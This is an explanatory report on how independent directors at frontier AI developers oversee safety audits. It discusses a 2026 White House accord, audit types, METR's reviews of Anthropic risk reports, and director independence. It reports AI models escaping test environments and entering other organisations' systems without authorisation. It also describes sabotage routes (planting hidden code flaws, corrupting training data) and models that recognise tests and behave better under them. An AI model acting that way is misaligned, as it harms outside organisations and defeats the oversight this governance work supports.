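# Board oversight of AI safety at frontier developers: how independent directors review audit reports

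## What boards do, and what the 2026 White House accord asks of them

Board oversight of AI safety means that a company's directors supervise how its executives handle the dangers of the AI models the company builds. It matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to have an independent board committee that receives safety reports from staff and outside auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems they describe. How much such a committee can achieve depends first on how boards work in general.

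### Directors, committees and the reports they read

A board of directors is a small group, often around ten people, that holds final authority over a company. Shareholders usually elect the directors, though at some AI developers a trust or non-profit foundation chooses some or all of them. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest transactions, and is responsible for the company's conduct. The executives, known as management, run the company from week to week, deciding which model to train, which tests to run and when to release. Because the chief executive commonly sits on the board, much of the oversight falls to the independent directors, who are not executives and have no tie to the company or its controllers that could sway their judgment.

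A board of ten with a full agenda cannot work through an audit line by line, so boards give detailed work to committees of three or four directors, who report back to the rest. The best-known example is the audit committee, which at companies listed on US stock exchanges consists only of independent directors. It chooses the accounting firm that examines the company's books, meets that firm without executives present, and follows up on the weaknesses the accountants report. The full board remains responsible for the result. The committee adds time, some expertise, and a place where directors can hear bad news without the people who caused it present. A board safety committee applies the same arrangement to safety risk.

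Directors do this work part-time, usually alongside other jobs, and may meet only a few times a year. A director of a frontier developer cannot inspect a model to see whether its safeguards work. Nearly everything directors know about the company comes from written reports and presentations, usually prepared by somebody inside it. This gives executives a good deal of power over what a board believes, even without lying. They can leave a failed test out of a summary because a later run passed, or mention a serious gap only on page 60. Board oversight therefore depends heavily on who writes the reports, who may edit them before they reach the board, and whether the writer can talk to the directors alone.

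### The three lines model

Auditors and risk managers classify the writers of such reports using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, endorsed it in 2013 as the "three lines of defence" and revised it in 2020. The first line is the people who run an activity and its controls. The second line is specialists in risk, security or compliance, who set standards and check and challenge the first line's work, but they too report to management. The third line is internal audit, whose staff examine governance, risk management and controls across the company. They report to the board, so the executives they criticise have less power over them.

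For a filter that blocks requests for help with making a pathogen, the first line is the engineers who build and tune it. The second line might be a safety team that tries to get dangerous requests past the filter and confirms that somebody ran the required tests before launch. Internal audit, the third line, would then check whether the safety team did this work and whether the engineers closed the gaps it reported. An external auditor, from outside the company, checks the company's claims and controls against stated criteria. The board sits above the three lines and hears from each of them and from the external auditor. Each additional check gives directors more assurance, meaning justified confidence in something they did not verify themselves. People further from the work have less reason to overstate its quality, but they usually know less about it.

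### The Accord's four layers

The Accord is one page long, with signatures on a second page. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. President Trump also signed. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signing followed a series of disclosures about models that had escaped their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of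 their own.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* both quote the commitments at length in the same words. The commitments begin with technical controls. Each company is to track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both while it trains them and once they are in use. The Accord's examples of areas to watch are chemical threats, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Each company must also prevent its models from breaking into computer systems or using them in ways nobody intended. (Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend.) The reference to training matters in practice because the break-ins that Anthropic reported began in test environments, not in products that customers were using.

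Next, the company must "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company remedies any issues. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then makes its own assessment of whether all three operate as intended. Finally, each company designates an independent board committee "to oversee and receive reports from" the teams that operate the controls and "the internal and external auditors and evaluators". The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

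The outside auditor is to establish only whether controls operate as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. If the pathogen filter works as its engineers designed it but the design is too weak, an auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, and the company would have kept this part of its promise.

The Accord also does not specify whether the internal team reports to management or to directors. In the three lines model, that team looks like the second line, and the technical controls belong to the first. None of the Accord's layers creates an internal audit function, although the committee is to receive reports from "internal" auditors. A company whose internal team answers to the chief executive would arguably comply. Its committee would then depend on the external auditor for any account that executives had no chance to shape, and the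 Accord allows the company to let executives choose that auditor. For financial audits at listed companies, the audit committee makes that choice.

### The timetable of 3 December

The September text gave no dates, but the White House supplied some on 3 December, after members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, connects the meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal coordinating group that Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNA reported the main points of the White House statement, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes the passage on technical controls more fully.

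| Layer of the Accord | Step announced on 3 December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for controls that monitor alignment in critical areas | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" | 31 December 2026 |
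| Board committee | "Will aim" to have the committee meet and review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's wording is weakest on the board's role. The signatories "committed" to the minimum standards but said only that they "will aim" to have a committee meet. The committee's task also narrowed between September and December. Reviewing "compliance with the Accord" could mean only confirming that a team exists and that an auditor has a contract, which is much less than overseeing the controls and ensuring that the company fixes what the auditor finds.

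The order of the dates also limits what directors can review at a first meeting. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have one month to learn the company's controls, test them and write up the results. The minimum standards might not take effect until the day the committee meets. Unless a company runs well ahead of this schedule or already has an auditor at work, its directors will have little audit evidence to review in January and will spend the meeting on plans and appointments.

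### What the text leaves open

The Accord requires both the auditor and the committee to be "independent" but does not define the word for either. Company law and stock exchange rules contain several tests of independence for directors, which do not always agree, but there are fewer established tests for AI safety auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains mainly that the Accord has no rule on who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore, she writes, meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped design. Another of her examples directly concerns directors. If a developer disputes a serious finding or presses the evaluator to narrow its scope, even a well-run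 process for fixing problems starts from a wrong description of the risk. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that demand it, but the Accord's text clearly does omit the rules Desai says are missing.

The Accord also sets no minimum scope for audits and no interval between them. It gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats only as examples, introduced by the phrase "areas like". Business Standard notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The signatories are to work out standards and best practices among themselves at regular meetings. It is also somewhat unclear which board must act. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has its own board, and CNA's list of companies at the December meeting includes SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI, which the Accord names.

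The signatories also did not promise to publish audit reports, summaries of them, or the names of the committee's members. An outsider may have no way to learn whether a committee met, even though the four layers together are, according to the Accord, meant to give each company, its customers and the public confidence that the technology operates as intended.

The duty to "ensure" that a company remedies a problem is strong, but the Accord does not specify what powers a committee should have to fulfill it. The text would allow a committee to block a release until it consents, or merely to advise the chief executive and ask again at the next meeting. Nothing in the four layers ties the reports to the date of a release, so a committee could also learn of a serious flaw after the model is already on sale without departing from the text.

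A signatory that does none of this faces no sanction. Mascellino points out that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump himself called it "morally binding". The government also has no part in the checking. In June 2026 Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move in the other direction, towards what Trump called self-policing.

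### The case for a voluntary start

The administration deliberately chose to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" and that the companies would be "policing each other". The first claim has some force, since a developer whose model causes a disaster may not survive it. It is weaker where the damage falls on outsiders, as it did when models broke into other organisations' systems, and where a company that stops to fix a fault falls behind a rival that does not. The accord's text gives little support to the claim that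 companies will police each other. Each company polices itself with its own staff, its own directors and an auditor it pays, and the signatories act together only by meeting to discuss standards. Even these meetings carry a risk, because agreements among competitors can breach antitrust law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

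A better argument for the pledge is that it is faster than legislation. Its timetable ends in December, about four months after the signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements, was still before Congress in late October. Another argument is that nobody has yet settled how to audit a frontier developer. A statute written now could lock in immature methods, while companies that try several approaches may show legislators which of them work. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for standards across the industry. A promise to let an outsider in is a real change for companies that have until now done most of the safety testing of their own models.

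An earlier pledge offers some evidence of whether companies keep such promises. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety testing, information sharing and the labelling of AI-generated content. Nvidia and others joined later. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported after the 2024 election that Google and Salesforce had issued progress updates. A review by MIT Technology Review had found advances in adversarial testing, cybersecurity and watermarking, but more work to do on public reporting of what systems can do and on channels for outsiders to report problems. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep to the pledge under a new president, only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop also found it unclear whether the companies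 had made their improvements because of the pledge.

The 2026 commitments are easier to check than most of those, because a company either has a board committee that met by 31 January 2027 or does not. But customers, investors and legislators will know only if the company chooses to disclose this or a law requires it to.

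## The safety reports that reach directors

Under the Accord, a board committee is to receive reports from people with very different jobs. Some work inside the company, in one of the three lines. Others are outsiders, who may test a model, audit the controls, review management's risk report, or investigate an incident. Companies tend to call any of these an independent assessment, although a director can draw quite different conclusions from each.

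| Report | Who writes it | Who pays | What the author can see | What directors can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management's risk report | Safety staff who answer to the executives | The company | Almost everything | How large management thinks the risks are, and why | Whether management is too optimistic |
| Internal oversight team's check | Specialists who answer to the executives | The company | Controls and test results | Whether staff ran the tests and whether the controls work | What executives removed from the text |
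| Internal audit report | Auditors who answer to the board | The company | In principle, everything | Whether risk management works as a whole | Dangers that the auditors lack the skill to recognise |
| External model evaluation | Outside testers | The developer, or the testers' own funders | One model, often just before release | What the model can do, or tends to do, under test | How the company uses and guards the model |
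| External audit of controls | Outside auditors | Usually the developer | Records, systems and staff within an agreed scope | Whether the controls meet stated criteria | Anything outside the scope |
| External review of a risk report | Outside researchers | The developer, or the researchers' own funders | The unredacted report and management's answers to questions | Whether the evidence supports management's conclusion | Whether management left evidence out |
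| External incident investigation | Outside researchers or consultants | The developer, or the investigators' own funders | Logs and staff connected with one event | What went wrong, and why | How many similar events nobody noticed |

### Reports by management and its own specialists

Anthropic has committed to issuing a risk report every three to six months. In February 2026 its staff also assessed the risk that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, would commit sabotage, meaning act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They examined eight routes, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models, and listed the factors that made each one unlikely. Nobody outside the company could have assembled that much detail, but the staff were assessing a product that their employer sells.

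Directors also need to know which version of such a report they have. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that Anthropic showed to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The company's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both versions were arguably accurate, but a director with only the public one would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

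The internal oversight team's report is narrower. It should establish whether staff ran the required tests and fixed what failed last time, and whether monitors and filters work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does something similar for risk reports, and wrote its own review of the Opus 4.6 report. Insiders know where to look and can watch a control fail as it happens, but the executives they criticise may also set their budget and edit their text.

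### The case for internal audit

None of these authors has the job of reporting to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that does. Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean the third line of the three lines model, which usually reports to the directors through the audit committee. People often use the term more loosely for any check by a company's own staff.

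The argument for an internal audit team starts from three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, a developer can do little to stop a released model from causing harm, and frontier developers do not seem to follow best practice in risk governance. An internal audit team could find safety practices that do not work and give the board a more accurate picture of the current risk. It could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, so an engineer who believed that a manager had hidden a failed test could tell someone who did not work for that manager.

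Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. The last limit may be the hardest to overcome at an AI developer. An experienced bank auditor can confirm that a test took place and that somebody signed the result, but may not know whether the test could have detected the danger.

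Schuett found no earlier investigation of internal audit at frontier developers. The studies he cites from other organizations associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, and well-run companies may just be more willing to pay for auditors.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices, the most important of which is what to audit. A model-level audit checks whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves and whether its filters withstand attacks. It gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date fast as people find new ways around the filters. A system-level audit covers the technology around the model, such as access controls, monitoring,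 incident response and the protection of the model's weights (the files that contain a trained model). Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of this work. A governance-level audit examines who may approve a release, who may override a safeguard, and how warnings are passed up the company. It costs least and stays valid longest. On its own, though, it could pass a company with a good approval procedure but worthless tests, which is one reason to combine the levels.

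Gomez and colleagues also compare three ways to staff the audit function. A company can employ its own auditors, outsource the work to another firm, or appoint its own chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. They favour the third option because it limits the most sensitive material to a few insiders while the outside specialists make the work more credible. Auditors who can read logs and code give better assurance than those who see only policies and organisation charts, but each additional person with access could leak what they see. Companies can reduce that risk with tiered access, secure rooms, or access that expires.

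Annual audits would also lag behind model releases. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so about three would pass between audits. They recommend different intervals for different subjects, which would let a company examine its fast-changing filters far more often than its approval procedure. Writing in December 2025, they found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance, organisational controls or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside checks covered particular model capabilities and standard security certificates.

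### What outsiders check

The most established outside report is the model evaluation. OpenAI's account of its external testing says the company arranged outside tests of GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. METR (2026) evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. It received both the finished model and a version without the usual restrictions, along with the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

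Such a test has limits that better testing cannot remove. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three. Some of the worst failures may occur while the company is using a model internally, long before outsiders receive it. Many risks depend as much on the monitors and procedures around the model as on the model itself. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside developers, but the break-ins from test environments in 2026 support it.

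An audit of controls would fill much of that gap, but frontier developers have published few. The closest example may be METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. These agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Incident investigations start from a known failure, so they can trace causes that a general audit might miss. But investigators depend on what the company preserved and how long they are allowed to stay. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered worse than a human's.

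Payment for outside assessments varies. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no money for its assessments, though developers give it access to models and free usage. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers to grant it access for future assessments.

### How much confidence an audit can give

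*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller audit than any developer has yet undergone. The auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it has not released, and would examine deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The comparison with best practice makes this audit stricter than the Accord's check, which a weak filter could pass if it worked as designed.

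Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the organisation. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. At AAL-3, auditors would rely even less on the company's statements and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Technical and organisational obstacles still prevent audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

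Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This may include access to the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on site, or an AI system could summarise material that the company will not show to outsiders.

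Directors would especially like an auditor to tell them whether management is hiding something. On this scale, only AAL-4 offers that, and it does not exist yet. A clean report at AAL-1 means that the auditor found nothing wrong in material that largely came from the company.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that directors receive the full audit report even where the public gets a redacted one, and that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. A change to a model or its software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so a committee that meets quarterly would otherwise often rely on conclusions about a system that has since changed. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to carry out such audits.

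### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic sent METR its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 for outside review, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail. Anthropic provided the unredacted report and a draft of the Alignment Stress-Testing team's internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore examine management's reasoning closely, but it was mostly judging Anthropic's own argument, based on evidence Anthropic had chosen.

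Anthropic cut five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged whether the stated reasons were right, whether each cut was fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing text mattered to its own disagreements. It accepted all five cuts, with small objections. It found that one of the four passages cut to protect intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

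METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. It fully agreed on five of the eight routes to catastrophe and mostly agreed on the other three. It was less sure of the general claims supporting that conclusion, and marked itself "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests.

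METR rated each problem as minor, significant (it creates real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the conclusion standing) or critical (it probably changes the conclusion). It found none that was critical. Its two main objections were:

- **Tests the model might recognise.** Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model knew that it was in a test. Meanwhile, METR pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that there was more.
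- **Weak evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.** The main support was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees, which METR did not think would reliably pick up a worrying new capability.

Anthropic's answers to questions eased some of METR's concerns. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. METR was largely reassured to hear that staff had done a basic manual check of those environments. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on covert side tasks, which meant that the model was probably less capable of such deception than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

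METR was also more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A committee deciding whether to approve the release would not have had this evidence.

Two months later METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on whether its models could automate research and development, and was much more critical. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, and accepted it only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A director who read only the last line of each review would have seen METR agree twice, and would have missed that management's evidence was inadequate in the second case.

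### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same for his company.

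Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun to give METR this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions.

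Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly and runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include financial independence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on one client, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no evaluator should have other significant business with the developer.

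OpenAI began with four narrower pilots on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

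These terms let assessors see much less than an employee can. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of the pledge. This gap is the most serious for a board, because directors need to know about compliance at least as much as about the model. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled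 standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has also accepted that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close socially to the people it examines, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

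It is also unclear whether the evaluators report to directors. The accounts by NDTV and Boise State Public Radio mention no direct line to either board. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI has linked its pilots to the Accord. Under the Accord, the committee should receive evaluators' reports. A copy of the published text might technically satisfy that, but directors would then see the same redactions as everybody else, and those can matter a great deal. After METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, a House of Commons committee asked about the passages that Anthropic had removed. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to supply them and accepted that the cuts make METR's work hard for others to verify. A board does not face this obstacle if it asks for the full text,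 because the secrets belong to the company it governs.

### The anatomy of a finding

Directors can act on a report most easily, whoever writes it, when it sets out each problem as a finding. Auditors usually build a finding from the same few parts. The developer and the facts in the right-hand column are invented.

| Part | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What should be the case | The company's safety framework requires a monitor to record every session in which an AI agent can change production code |
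| Condition | What the auditor found | Of 200 such sessions in October, 34 had no record |
| Cause | Why the gap exists | Engineers had introduced a new tool for running agents, and nobody was responsible for telling the monitoring team |
| Effect | What the gap has led to, or could | Staff would not have noticed an agent planting a flaw in the code. Without records, the auditor cannot tell whether one did |
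| Severity | How much it matters | High: 17% of the sessions checked had no monitoring, and a hidden flaw could reach customers |
| Management's response | Whether management agrees, who will fix it, and by when | The head of infrastructure accepts the facts but rates the severity as medium. She will connect the tool by 15 January, and the auditor will check a new sample in February |

If a finding cites no criterion, management can reply that it never promised to monitor every session. This is a problem for AI auditors, who often have only the developer's own framework to measure against. Whether the repair lasts depends on the cause the auditor identifies. If the auditor had written only that an engineer forgot to connect the tool, the company could connect it, close the finding, and repeat the mistake with the next tool.

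A summary could easily understate the effect by saying that the auditor found no evidence of harm. That would be true in this example, but only because the records that might contain the evidence do not exist. Disagreements are most likely to appear in severity ratings, and here the auditor and the head of infrastructure accept the same facts but rate them differently. If the company sends its directors only a list of open findings with management's ratings, they will see a medium-severity problem with a January deadline and have no reason to ask about the 34 sessions.

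## When a director or a committee counts as independent

A director who is told only that a finding has medium severity and a January deadline can still ask for the full finding. To do so, she has to doubt executives who know far more than she does and may influence whether she keeps her seat. Independence rules are meant to make it easier to question them. The Accord does not define "independent", so each signatory can adopt an existing definition or write its own.

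### The formal tests

The best-known definitions of an independent director come from the two main US stock exchanges, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq, which apply them to the companies they list. Members of a listed company's audit committee must also pass a stricter test set by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

| | NYSE | Nasdaq | SEC rule for audit committees |
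|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | No material relationship with the company | No relationship that would interfere with independent judgment | No affiliation with the company |
| Former employees | Barred for three years | Barred for three years | No waiting period |
| Pay from the company, apart from directors' fees | Up to $120,000 in a year | Up to $120,000 in a year | None |
| Trade between the company and the director's own firm | Up to $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is more | Up to $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more | No limit on ordinary trade, but her firm may not sell the company legal, consulting or financial advice |
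| Large shareholding | No bar in itself | No bar in itself | May count as affiliation above 10% of the votes |

The limits on trade are high for large firms. Suppose a director of an AI developer with revenue of $50 billion also runs a bank with revenue of $20 billion, and the bank buys AI services from the developer. The bank could spend $400 million a year with the developer before she automatically failed the NYSE test, and $2.5 billion before she failed Nasdaq's. Below those limits, the board decides whether the relationship compromises her independence, so directors are judging their own colleague.

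The exchanges' rules require independent directors to hold a majority of board seats and to fill the audit, executive pay and nominations committees. Neither exchange requires a company to have a safety committee or, if it has one, to make it independent. A "controlled company", in which one person, group or firm holds more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from all of these requirements except the one for the audit committee.

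Courts in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, sometimes look beyond financial ties. A 2003 case involved two Stanford professors whom the software company Oracle had asked to investigate alleged insider trading by some of its directors. The professors had no financial stake in the result, but one of the accused also taught at Stanford, and others had given the university money or might do so. The judge held that the professors had not shown they were independent. People in AI safety often move between the same few laboratories, non-profits and government offices, so such ties matter at least as much as consulting fees.

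### What the formal tests leave out

Neither exchange's test of independence covers who can remove a director, though that may be the most useful thing to know about her. If the chief executive can vote her off the board, she can act independently only as long as he allows it.

The rules also don't count directors' own fees against their independence, however large the fees are, though companies often pay them partly in shares. A director with many shares loses money when she votes to delay a profitable model. She would also lose money if the model caused a disaster that ruined the company, but the loss from the delay is certain and comes sooner.

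A director also needs the resources to disagree. The SEC's rule gives audit committees the authority to hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, but no equivalent rule covers safety committees. Without advisers, a director must find the time and the technical knowledge herself.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's safety committee was not independent by any definition when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, because Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members. He was still a member when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee that September and Kolter became its chair.

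OpenAI has had two boards since it restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group, which builds the models. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, so the Group's board cannot dissolve it.

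State officials made this separation one of their terms for allowing the restructuring. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee's chair would not be a director of the company, although he may attend its board meetings as an observer. Within a year, at least one more "current" Foundation director was to serve only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, and the company's board decides who qualifies. It reserves three of the company's committees for independent directors, but its only such requirement for the safety committee is the condition on the chair.

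Nearly all the other directors sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends this overlap as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 the Foundation added two more directors to both boards, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial group BNY. Inside Philanthropy noted in August that Kolter was the only Foundation director without a vote at the company.

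A group of lawyers and former OpenAI staff who had campaigned against the restructuring made the most detailed criticism. Their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal, but argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors would mean little if the people using it were loyal mainly to the company, and that they would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The group also objects that OpenAI counts some directors as independent although they have dealings with it through other firms. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs a start-up that builds customer-service agents, and Adam D'Angelo's company Quora sells access to OpenAI's models through an app.

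The memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security issues. A director who sits on both boards therefore has the same duty on each when deciding whether a model is safe to release, which makes the overlap less damaging to safety than it looks. A conflict is more likely to arise earlier, when somebody has to decide whether a shorter testing schedule is a safety issue or a commercial one.

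The Foundation's own wealth is harder to dismiss as a conflict of interest. At the restructuring, it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases. Even if Kolter owned no shares, he could still know that halting a launch would cost the charity he serves a great deal of money.

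### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI's newest committee member shows how poorly the formal tests fit this field. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI alignment researchers, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer at the company. With him, the committee has two members who are not also responsible for the company's business results.

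Christiano's appointment may or may not fulfil the promise of a second Foundation-only director. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer does not count. But Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to appoint a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and by that standard Christiano is close to what the critics wanted.

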